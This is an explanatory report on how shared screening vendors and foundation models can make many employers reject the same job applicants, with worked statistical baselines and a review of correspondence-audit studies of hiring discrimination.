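# Measuring correlated rejection when many employers rely on the same underlying model

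## How employers come to share a screening model

Correlated rejection occurs when applicants rejected by one employer are more likely to be rejected by a second than the two employers' separate rejection rates imply. Much of this correlation is unremarkable. For example, every hospital will rightly reject a nurse without a licence. The correlation becomes a problem when the shared cause is a mistake, and automated screening has created a new way for one mistake to affect many employers at once.

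Many employers buy the software that scores, ranks or filters their applicants from the same few companies, called screening vendors. Vendors may build this software on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic monoculture" for the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The opposite, in which they use many different models, is a polyculture. An employer cannot detect a monoculture from its own files, because they record only its own decisions and don't show whether other firms rejected the same good candidate for the same reason.

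### One application, stage by stage

Suppose a man applies for an analyst's job through a large company's careers page. Such pages usually run on an applicant tracking system, which collects applications and records how far each has got. He fills in a form and uploads a résumé. Some employers then send him to another site. Clients of pymetrics, the vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks.

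Employers often apply plain rules before scoring applicants. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that first remove everyone who lacks a stated credential, such as a degree or a professional licence, and then rank whoever is left. Almost half of the companies surveyed also discarded résumés with an employment gap of more than six months. An applicant who took eight months off to nurse a parent can therefore be rejected by firm after firm before a recruiter opens his application, because many firms chose the same rule, even if none of them uses artificial intelligence.

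The next step is an automated score, which takes different forms. A pymetrics model scored a person's gameplay with a number between 0 and 1. Workday, whose tracking system is the most common among the largest US companies, sells a tool called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials and rates the fit as strong, good, fair or low. Workday gave that description in an age-discrimination suit, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted it in its 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. In Ashby's tracking system, the employer writes criteria and a built-in AI model checks each résumé against them.

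Someone has to set a cutoff before a score can be used to screen applicants. At pymetrics the cutoff was 0.5, with scores below it labeled "do not recommend" and scores above it "recommend." Some clients preferred to have the upper group split in two, and others received results in five tiers.

How recruiters use a model's result depends a good deal on how many people applied. According to Vivian's *How we use artificial intelligence*, an account of its own use of Ashby, recruiters review every result and make the final decision themselves. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each. Bommasani and colleagues judge that nobody could read them all, and they treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They also cite earlier work on smaller pools, where applicants from the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. A low score may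 therefore nearly rule out an applicant at one firm but only reduce their chances at another.

If a recruiter likes an application, the employer phones or writes to the applicant. A callback is an employer's attempt to contact an applicant after reading or scoring the application. Interviews follow, and perhaps an offer. Most applications never get that far. Fuller and colleagues surveyed people who were, or had once been, out of work or short of hours, and asked about the previous five years. On average, those who had applied for any jobs reported 25 applications, five invitations to a further round and 1.7 offers of full-time work.

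### Where the employer's own choices enter

Employers can influence how a purchased model screens applicants. A pymetrics client picked at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and the vendor trained the model to tell their game results from those of random people in its database. Bommasani and colleagues call this choice of employees the client's main influence on the model. Ashby's customers write their own criteria. Workday's matching tool works from the job posting, so the posting's wording affects the matches, but employers do not always write it carefully. Of the employers that Fuller and colleagues surveyed, 72% reused the old posting for middle-skills jobs or changed it only slightly.

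An employer may also have the whole feature turned off. Workday lets its customers turn Candidate Skills Match on or off, and Greenhouse, another maker of tracking systems, lets its customers do the same with its AI features.

Two customers of one vendor may screen almost identically or quite differently, depending on what they have in common. Two employers' screening tools can be related in four distinct ways: they can be the same model, different models from one vendor, products from different vendors built on the same foundation model, or separate models with overlapping training data.

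### Four degrees of sharing

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that were each used by more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applies to both employers in a pair, for jobs screened by their shared model, gets the same score twice but probably thinks they had two chances. These counts may be too low, because the vendor could have listed one model under two identifiers.

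**Different models from one vendor.** Most of the 555 models in the pymetrics data served a single employer, and each client's model was trained on data from that client's own staff. But the models assessed applicants on largely the same data. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored a person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. If a distracted applicant did badly in the balloon-popping game, which measures risk tolerance, all their pymetrics applications in that period used the same result, though each model could weigh it differently.

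The same language model may be scoring résumés for an employer that uses Greenhouse and one that uses its rival Ashby. Companies that sell software to businesses often publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle their customers' data. Greenhouse's lists include OpenAI and Anthropic as hosts of large language models. Pinpoint, a smaller maker of applicant tracking systems, lists Anthropic as the provider of its AI tooling. Ashby's *AI Notetaker* page lists both OpenAI and Anthropic.

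The evidence shows only that these products may share a model. The vendors name their suppliers but not the model or its version, and OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several models. The vendors also do not say which supplier is used for which feature. Ashby's statement appears in a help page about software that takes notes in meetings, so it is weak evidence about résumé screening. Even products that use the same model can give it different criteria and instructions, which can also vary by job.

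Some employers probably share a model without going through a screening vendor. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that many organisations, including government agencies and smaller companies, use general-purpose language models for hiring without adapting them. They also cite anecdotes of recruiters doing so without their employer's approval, but note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

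Two models built by different teams can make the same mistake if both learned it from the same records. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) counts similar datasets, as well as similar models, as a source of monoculture. At pymetrics, for example, every model drew its contrast group from one database. Overlap between two rival hiring vendors is much harder to document. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, told Smith that most hiring vendors keep their data "under lock and key" (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026).

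Outsiders lack most of the information they would need to tell which employers share a model. Vendors do not generally disclose which foundation model their product uses to read résumés, what instructions the model is given, when they replace one version with another, or how many customers have turned the feature on. HR Dive reported that it took a court order for Workday to hand over a list of the customers that had enabled one set of AI features.

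### How common automated screening is

The soundest recent figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. In that survey, 39% of organisations used AI in HR, and 27% used it in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

Recruiting covers much more than screening, however. In an earlier SHRM survey of 2,040 HR professionals, conducted in February 2025, 43% of organisations used AI in HR, 51% used it to support recruiting, and 44% used it to screen résumés. Each percentage seems to apply only to the group before it, which would mean that roughly 10% of all organisations screened résumés with AI (0.43 × 0.51 × 0.44). An applicant's chance of encountering such a tool is probably higher, because very large employers use AI more and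 attract more applications.

Other sources put the share of employers that screen applicants automatically much higher, at over 90%. Bommasani and colleagues give this figure in their opening sentence. *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), a World Economic Forum article that promotes an AI interviewing product, gives it without a source. Castleman and colleagues are more cautious, writing that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on these tools.

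The widely quoted figures for employers that filter or rank applicants by software, 94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs, appear to come from *Hidden Workers*, and people now read more into them than the survey supports. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, all at companies with at least 50 employees. Of these, 63% said their company used a recruiting management system (75% in the United States). The 94% and 92% seem to describe only the companies that had such a system. If so, a little under 60% of the whole sample filtered or ranked applicants by software. A filter on a degree, a licence or a six-month employment gap was enough to count. The figures are decent evidence that such rules were widespread in 2020, but they are almost no evidence about machine learning, and they predate the current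 generation of language models.

Newer surveys can also mislead. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), from the career site MyPerfectResume, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human resources employees. The gap between that figure and SHRM's 27% three months earlier is too wide to treat the two as measures of the same thing.

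### How few vendors

Evidence on concentration is better, though it concerns tracking systems more than the models inside them. Jobscan examined the careers pages of all Fortune 500 companies in June 2026 for its *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) and detected a tracking system at 487 of them. Just over 40% of the 500 used Workday, and 12% used SuccessFactors. Someone who applied to ten of these companies at random would encounter Workday's system about four times on average.

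The market looks less concentrated beyond the Fortune 500. Among 13,130 companies whose postings Jobscan's users had scanned since 2016, Greenhouse had 19.0%, Workday 17.5%, Lever 15.6% and iCIMS 14.4%. Jobscan sells résumé tools, and this wider sample reflects where its customers apply, so the order of the leaders is less reliable than the Fortune 500 count.

Vendors' totals are higher but need careful interpretation. Workday (2026) claims that more than 11,500 organisations, including over 65% of the Fortune 500, use its products, but that count includes customers of its finance software. For assessment tools specifically, Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms as of May 2023.

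Counting the employers on each applicant tracking system can overstate or understate how much screening technology they share. Two companies on Workday may have different features switched on, or none, while companies on different systems may still share a component. According to Jobscan, Paradox, a recruiting chatbot owned by Workday, also plugs into SuccessFactors, Greenhouse, iCIMS and Lever.

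### Wrongful rejection and adverse impact

In this report, a wrongful rejection is the rejection of someone who could have done the job, whether or not it was unlawful. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 88% of employers with a recruiting system believed that it screened out qualified high-skills candidates who did not match the exact criteria, and 94% believed the same of middle-skills candidates. These figures are executives' impressions. Wrongful rejections are harder to measure, because nobody observes how a rejected person would have performed. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more, so preferring the weaker candidate was always an error. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs.

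Researchers outside a company usually have to rely on callbacks to study its hiring. In a correspondence audit, they send fictitious applications to real vacancies, randomly vary a detail such as the name, and compare the replies. Because the résumés are otherwise equally good on average, a difference in callback rates suggests that the detail affected the replies. In the largest study of US employers, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021.

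Adverse impact, a separate concept from discrimination law, means that a hiring step selects one group at a rate well below that of the most selected group. The usual US threshold is four fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same job, and the software passes 120 from A and 42 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, and their ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. Group B would have needed at least 48 passes to reach it.

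Chance can produce a low ratio when few people apply, so Bommasani and colleagues, following federal guidance, also require statistical significance. They divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, using the pass rate of both groups together (here 162 out of 300, or 54%):

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.95

A result counts if z is 1.96 or more, so this job shows adverse impact. If only 20 people from A and 10 from B had applied, and 12 and 4 of them had passed, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but z would be about 1.0 and the result would not count.

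The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, and US guidance applies it one job at a time. If the software passes exactly 60% of each group, the ratio is 1.0 and the employer satisfies the rule. If ten employers run that model with the same cutoff on the same applicants, each gets a ratio of 1.0, and the same 40% of applicants fail all ten screens.

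## Systemic rejection and the rate expected by chance

Counting the applicants rejected by every employer is easy when ten employers apply the same model and cutoff to the same people. It is harder in practice because applicants choose different employers, which use different tools and reject at different rates. Some applicants will also be rejected everywhere by chance, even if the employers have nothing in common. The number rejected everywhere therefore means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

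### The table of outcomes

The data form a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each employer. Each cell records a pass or a rejection, or is blank if the person never applied there. In this invented example, six people each applied to two of three employers.

| Applicant | Employer X | Employer Y | Employer Z | Chance of two rejections under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | rejected | rejected | – | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
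| Ben | passed | passed | – | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Chloe | rejected | – | rejected | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Dev | passed | – | passed | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Eva | – | rejected | rejected | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Femi | – | passed | rejected | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Rejection rate | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | average 0.33 |

Ana, Chloe and Eva failed everywhere they applied. The observed systemic rejection rate is therefore 3 out of 6, or 50%.

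The independence baseline starts from the bottom row. X rejected half of its applicants, and so did Y. If the two decided independently, someone who applied to both would get two rejections with probability 0.25. Z is stricter, so anyone who applied there has a higher figure. The average over the six applicants is 0.33, which means that independence predicts two people with nothing but rejections, and the table has three. In symbols, with N applicants and rⱼ for the rejection rate of employer j:

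observed rate = (number of applicants whose every application failed) / N

baseline = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ rⱼ

The product for applicant i covers only the employers that i applied to.

Bommasani and colleagues explain the baseline by replacing each applicant with two strangers. Ana, for example, would be replaced by one person drawn at random from X's applicants and another from Y's, and the baseline is how often both would fail. The strangers are drawn independently, so if real applicants fail at both employers more often than these pairs do, and the sample is large enough to rule out a fluke, the excess comes from something about the same person applying to both. One extra person out of six could easily be a fluke.

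Applicants who sent only one application can't contribute to the comparison, because for them one rejection counts as rejection everywhere. The rate expected by chance also differs greatly between people who sent two applications and people who sent ten, so it makes sense to calculate the observed and expected rates separately for each number of applications.

The excess can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first mathematical definition of outcome homogenization, divides the observed rate by the expected one. A ratio of 1 means no excess, and the table above gives 1.5. Subtracting the expected rate instead gives an excess of 17 percentage points. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and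 colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems that label the emotion in a photographed face. The difference grew as human annotators disagreed more about the right label, but the ratio was greatest where they disagreed least. Ratios also have little room to rise when employers are very selective. If ten employers each reject 95% of applicants, the expected rate is already about 60%, so even if they all used one identical model, the ratio would reach only about 1.6. Anyone reporting an excess should give both the observed and expected rates.

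### Employers that reject at different rates

The baseline is one probability in a Poisson-binomial distribution. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) defines this as the distribution of the sum of independent yes-or-no events that each have their own probability. For example, the number of heads in ten tosses of identical coins follows a binomial distribution, but if each coin is bent differently, the number follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. In hiring, each employer is like one of the bent coins, with its own probability of rejecting an applicant.

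Suppose someone applies to two employers that decide independently, one rejecting 60% of applicants and the other 90%. Both reject the applicant with probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and both pass the applicant with probability 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. Exactly one pass can happen in two ways, with total probability 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42. With ten employers the method is the same but the sums are longer, and the probability that all ten reject is still a single product.

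Toups and colleagues adopted this distribution as the baseline for groups of models with unequal error rates, and Bommasani and colleagues extended it to applicants who choose different employers. Using average rejection rates instead can make the baseline too high or too low. If an applicant applies to ten employers, five of which reject 60% of applicants and five 90%, the correct baseline is 4.6%. Using the average rate of 75% for all ten gives 5.6%, which hides some of the excess. If one applicant applies to two employers that reject 90% and another applies to two that reject 60%, the correct average baseline is 58.5%. Using a single market-wide rate of 75% gives 56.3%, which creates a false excess.

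Even a carefully computed baseline assumes that people who send many applications resemble each employer's usual applicants. They may not, because people who get an early offer stop applying. If ten employers each reject 75% of their usual applicants but 80% of these persistent ones, 10.7% of the persistent applicants would be rejected by all ten. That is nearly twice the baseline of 5.6%, even though the employers' decisions are independent.

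### Ten employers that each reject 75%

Ten employers each reject 75% of applicants, and everybody applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the share of applicants who fail everywhere is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056, or 5.6%

If all ten employers apply the same model and cutoff to the same information, they all reject the same 75% of applicants.

Most real groups of employers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation measures where. Two employers that decide independently would both reject the same applicant 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and two that always make the same decision would both reject 75% of applicants. If the observed rate of joint rejection is 60.9%, it is a quarter of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, so the intraclass correlation is 0.25.

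Going from pairs of employers to all ten requires a further assumption. The beta-binomial model supposes that each applicant has a personal chance of passing a screen, perhaps 0.8 for a strong applicant and 0.02 for a weak one, and that each employer decides independently using that chance. The personal chances follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance of passing is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this model for a language model's repeated attempts at one problem. The same mathematics applies here, with the applicant in place of the problem and the employers in place of the attempts.

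An intraclass correlation of 0.25 requires α + β + 1 = 4, so α + β = 3. Each employer passes 25% of applicants, so α = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which leaves β = 2.25. The chance of ten rejections in a row is B(α, β + 10)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. That expression simplifies to a product of ten fractions:

(2.25/3) × (3.25/4) × (4.25/5) × … × (11.25/12) = 0.272, or 27.2%

Each fraction is the chance that an applicant rejected by every employer so far is also rejected by the next. It is 75% at the first employer, 81% at the second and 94% at the tenth. The fraction rises because applicants whose chance of passing was low from the start make up a growing share of those still without a pass, not because individual applicants become less employable.

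| Applications sent | Independent employers | Intraclass correlation 0.25 | One identical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 40.5% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 27.2% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 17.3% | 75.0% |

Every employer rejects 75% of applicants in all three columns, but the chance of being rejected by every employer differs greatly. Under independence, applying to twenty employers instead of ten nearly eliminates that chance, but with a correlation of 0.25, about one applicant in six is still rejected by all twenty.

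The 27.2% depends on the beta curve as well as on the correlation. If instead all ten employers copy a single decision for a randomly chosen quarter of applicants, and make ten independent decisions for each of the rest, any two employers' decisions still have a correlation of 0.25, but 23.0% of applicants fail everywhere. Real data may follow neither pattern. Bay and Yearick show that the beta-binomial rate falls slowly, as a power of the number of applications, whereas Bommasani and colleagues found a roughly exponential decline in the pymetrics records.

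Ten applications at this correlation give the same chance of at least one pass as about four and a half independent ones, since 0.75 to the power 4.5 is roughly 27%, the chance that all ten are rejected. The standard formula for correlated samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation, gives 3.1 for ten applications, but that is the number of independent decisions that would estimate an average equally precisely.

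Differences in personal chances can only raise the rate above the baseline, whatever the shape of the curve. Bay and Yearick prove this for attempts that are interchangeable, and a simple example shows why. Suppose half of the applicants face a 95% chance of rejection at each of the ten employers and the other half face 55%, so the average is still 75%. Then 59.9% of the first half and 0.3% of the second half are rejected everywhere, for an overall rate of 30.1%. The rate rises because increasing the chance of rejection from 75% to 95% for one half adds far more applicants who are rejected everywhere than decreasing it to 55% for the other half removes.

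### Five ways to fail everywhere

An applicant can collect ten rejections out of ten for five different reasons, and it's easy to confuse them.

Chance here means separate luck at each employer. Of 1,000 applicants to the ten independent employers, about 56 will be rejected by all ten, though there is nothing unusual about them or the employers. The case is harder when a model scores two equally good applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 and the cutoff is 0.5. Which of them falls short is luck, but if ten employers use the score, that one piece of bad luck leads to ten rejections, and a baseline that assumes ten separate draws won't account for this. It is a shared model error, even though nobody could give a reason for the mistake.

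Real differences in suitability can produce an excess of systemic rejections without anyone making a mistake. If an accountant two years out of university applies for ten posts as finance director, ten firms can read her application separately and all correctly reject her. She might have had several offers if she had applied for junior posts. Suitability depends on both the person and the job, so an excess can come from which jobs people apply for as well as from how able they are.

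Employers may also share a lawful criterion. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues gives the example of people who try to become lawyers without passing the bar exam, whom every firm can justifiably reject. Someone who has practised law abroad for fifteen years but hasn't taken the local exam might be excellent at the job. Firms would reject her for not having passed the exam rather than for being unsuitable, and none would have made an error in applying the rule. The filter on employment gaps is harder to justify because no licensing body requires it, but if the law permits it, each employer is entitled to choose it.

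Several employers may reuse one measurement of an applicant, as pymetrics clients did with stored game results. Suppose a man loses his connection twice during a timed test, and eight employers' models use his low score. Even if all eight models are excellent, so that people who really are that slow do struggle in those jobs, all eight reject him wrongly because they use the same bad score. Moving some employers to a rival's model would not help him if the rival used that score too, but letting him retake the test would. A résumé is also a reused measurement. If a nurse forgets to list her licence, every hospital will reject her, though in that case the mistake is her own.

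Critics of monoculture worry most about shared model error. Suppose ten employers ask for "a degree or equivalent" and use products built on one language model. The model fails to recognise that an applicant's foreign diploma is equivalent to a bachelor's degree, so all ten products reject her. If the employers had asked for a degree from a domestic university, the same ten rejections would have resulted from a shared criterion. The table of outcomes doesn't record what the employers wanted, so we can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

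People can make correlated errors without using the same software. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) point out that hiring managers with the same social biases will mistakenly reject similar applicants. Toups and colleagues found an example outside hiring, in which two dermatologists and two machine-learning models had classified 656 images of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often than independence predicts, and their excess was larger than the models'. Human recruiters' decisions therefore can't be assumed to be independent, and a shared model may replace one correlated system with another.

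### Why the excess does not identify its cause

All of these causes except chance make an applicant who has been rejected once more likely to be rejected again, and the excess over the baseline measures only that increase, not its cause. Two labour markets with ten employers each could show the same excess for different reasons. In one market, half of the applicants lack the training for the job, and each employer, deciding separately, rejects 95% of them and 55% of the others. In the other, all the applicants are equally able, but half of them use a résumé layout that the employers' common software reads badly, and each employer rejects 95% of that half and 55% of the rest.

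As the calculation above showed, 30.1% of applicants are rejected everywhere in either market, against a baseline of 5.6%. The two tables of outcomes would look alike in every other respect too, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the markets. Telling them apart would take other evidence, such as whether the software's decision changes when a résumé's layout changes but its content doesn't, or whether employers with different software reject the same people.

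Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were, and they acknowledge that this weakens their finding on homogeneous outcomes. They note that the fictitious applicants Kline and colleagues sent to large US companies were rejected by every employer they applied to at close to the baseline rate, and suggest that the excess in the vendor's records may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithmic assessment. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so differences in suitability could hardly have produced an excess in that study. Real applicants differ a great deal, so the comparison does not show that separate employers would judge them independently.

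### The argument that every baseline is a choice

A better baseline would allow for differences between applicants, but Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that no single baseline is correct. In their view, any claim that decision-makers agree too much depends on the analyst's choice of null model and population. The null model describes what the results would look like if the decision-makers were independent, and the population is the set of decision-makers and cases included in the analysis.

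They make the argument with language models answering multiple-choice questions. Many studies use a null model based on accuracy alone. If two models each get 80% of questions right and their answers are independent, they will be right together or wrong together 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). But suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the other half right. Both still score 80% overall, but they now match 76% of the time. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report eight percentage points of excess agreement.

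Jo and colleagues allow for difficulty with item response theory, a method from psychometrics, the field concerned with measuring ability. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d measures how easy the question is, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. After fitting θ, d and a to the data, they subtract the predicted probability from each actual result, scored 1 or 0. They then check whether two models' residuals are positively correlated across questions. If so, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

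In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues tried four null models on two public sets of test results. HELM had 72 language models answering 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, and a Hugging Face leaderboard had 451 models answering 11,994 harder questions. Two of the null models came from earlier work, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). The other two were versions of item response theory, one that treated all questions as equally difficult and one that let difficulty vary. The three null models that ignored difficulty showed widespread positive correlation. Letting difficulty vary shrank it substantially, and some pairs of language models went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This pattern held in both sets of results, but Jo and colleagues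 present the correlations as heat maps, so it's hard to put one number on the change.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment undermines the suggestion from the first result that much of the apparent monoculture came only from some questions being harder than others. They kept the null model that allows for difficulty and changed which models they analysed. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year: 40 random forests, 15 small neural networks and 2 logistic regressions. Random forests trained on the same data should make similar mistakes, but when Jo and colleagues analysed the 40 forests alone, the excess correlation was indistinguishable from noise. It appeared as they added the logistic regressions, then the neural networks, and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded or failed at random regardless of the question. OpenAI's models in HELM likewise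 looked unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and correlated once they added other developers' models.

Jo and colleagues write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". These data include no independent measure of how hard each question is, so the fitting procedure infers difficulty from the answers and treats a question as hard when many models got it wrong. If all the models are alike, every mistake they share makes the question look hard, and no shared mistakes are left to count as excess.

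Their theorems show that any pattern of results, however correlated, is consistent with independence if the null model is flexible enough. To prove this for the ten employers, let an applicant's "quality" be a list of which employers will reject that person. The list fixes every decision, so the decisions count as independent once it is known. With ten employers, there are at most 1,024 such types of applicant. The resulting null model fits the results perfectly but doesn't explain why they are correlated.

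Less extreme models move in the same direction. Jo and colleagues prove that the unexplained correlation shrinks to zero as a series of increasingly flexible null models comes closer to matching the data. When they raised the number of separate abilities in their model from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations tended toward zero in both sets of test results. Very different estimates of ability and difficulty can fit the results about equally well, but a mixed population helps. Another theorem bounds how far apart such estimates can be, and the bound shrinks as the models and questions become more varied. Quadrupling the variety roughly halves the bound.

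This does not make every conclusion arbitrary. Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability and looked at where the models fell. In HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that tracked overall accuracy, which left open whether the models were independent or just too similar for anyone to tell. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models split into two clusters. The clusters appeared to depend on who had built the models, and neither accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained them. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture among those models. They advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the null model may account for, comparing the results under several defensible null models, and investigating any disagreement.

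### When an adjustment hides a harm

Applicant quality is the hiring counterpart of question difficulty, and adjusting for it can remove an excess entirely. In the earlier example, half the applicants face a 95% chance of rejection at each employer and half face a 55% chance. Without adjustment, the baseline is 5.6% and the excess is about 24 percentage points. If an analyst puts the two halves in separate groups, the baseline is 59.9% for the first and 0.3% for the second. The average is 30.1%, exactly the observed rate, so the excess is zero.

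That answer is right if the first half lack the training, but badly wrong if they merely have an awkward résumé layout, because the adjustment then treats the software's mistake as a fact about the applicants. The danger is greatest when the analyst infers quality from the rejections themselves. If ten employers use an identical model and all pass the same quarter of applicants, an analyst using a method like item response theory would conclude that those applicants are superb, that the others are hopeless, and that no correlation remains after adjusting for quality. The analyst would mistake the employers' total dependence on one model for independent recognition of merit.

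Toups and colleagues declined to correct their main results for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another. They did test how much difficulty would be needed to account for their excess. In a simple model with one group of hard cases and one of easy cases, about a quarter of the cases would have to be some three and a half times as likely as average to cause an error. They consider that quite extreme. I would not carry that judgement over to hiring, where

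## What correspondence audits measure and what they miss

An excess of systemic rejections is hard to interpret because outsiders cannot see how good a firm's real applicants are. In a correspondence audit, researchers write the applications themselves, so they know how the applicants differ. Economists have used these audits to measure discrimination for more than twenty years. Bommasani and colleagues found that the rate of systemic rejection in one audit's data was close to the independence baseline, but the audit's design made that result almost inevitable.

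### Why a random name can show a cause

A correspondence audit randomly assigns names such as Lakisha and Emily to résumés, so a callback gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the names, or more precisely from what employers infer from them. Among real applicants, the gap may also come from differences in schooling or experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan set the pattern for later work with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer services. The advertisements ran in the Boston Globe and the Chicago Tribune between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. The stronger ones had a little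 more experience and fewer gaps in employment, and often extras such as a certificate, a foreign language or an e-mail address. They then put an African-American-sounding name on one stronger and one weaker résumé, each chosen at random.

Applicants with white names got about one callback for every 10 résumés they sent (roughly 10%), and those with African-American names got about one for every 15 (roughly 7%). A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

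These figures describe employers in general but provide very little evidence about any one employer, because an employer who gets four résumés and calls one white-named applicant may have liked that résumé best.

### Estimating discrimination at a single firm

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) tested which companies discriminate by sending many applications to each of 108 employers. The researchers aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per employer, each in a different county. They sent each vacancy up to four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. In total, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 vacancies, with a break early in the pandemic.

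A contact was any phone call, e-mail or text message within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about two percentage points, or 9%. On average, they contacted men and women at the same rate, and applicants over 40 at a rate 0.6 points lower than younger ones. The racial gap is far smaller in relative terms than the 50% in the earlier study, but the two gaps are closer in percentage points (about two against three) because these employers replied to many more applications.

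A single vacancy gives only a crude estimate. With four applicants of each race, the gap can move only in steps of 25 percentage points. Kline and colleagues therefore averaged the gaps over all J vacancies sampled at a firm, and used the scatter among them to calculate a standard error:

firm gap = (1/J) × Σⱼ gapⱼ

standard error² = Σⱼ (gapⱼ − firm gap)² / (J × (J − 1))

The standard errors were still large. At the 23 firms with the clearest evidence of discrimination, they ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, about the size of the average gap. A ranking of the 108 firms by their raw gaps would therefore partly reflect chance.

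To separate luck from lasting behaviour, the researchers in effect multiplied the gap at one vacancy by the gap at another vacancy of the same firm. Luck at one is unrelated to luck at the other, so it cancels out over many such products, and their average estimates the square of the firm's true gap. From these products they calculated that the standard deviation of true gaps across firms was 1.9 points. The result was similar when they paired only vacancies from different waves of the experiment (1.7) or different states (1.8), so a firm's treatment of Black applicants seems fairly stable across time and place.

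They then adjusted each firm's estimate using the distribution across all firms, which mostly meant shrinking large gaps. The largest raw gap, at a company in auto sales and services, fell from 9.5 points to 8.4, and the gap at an insurance or real estate company fell from 2.8 to 1.8. They classified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of the 23 classifications to be wrong. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

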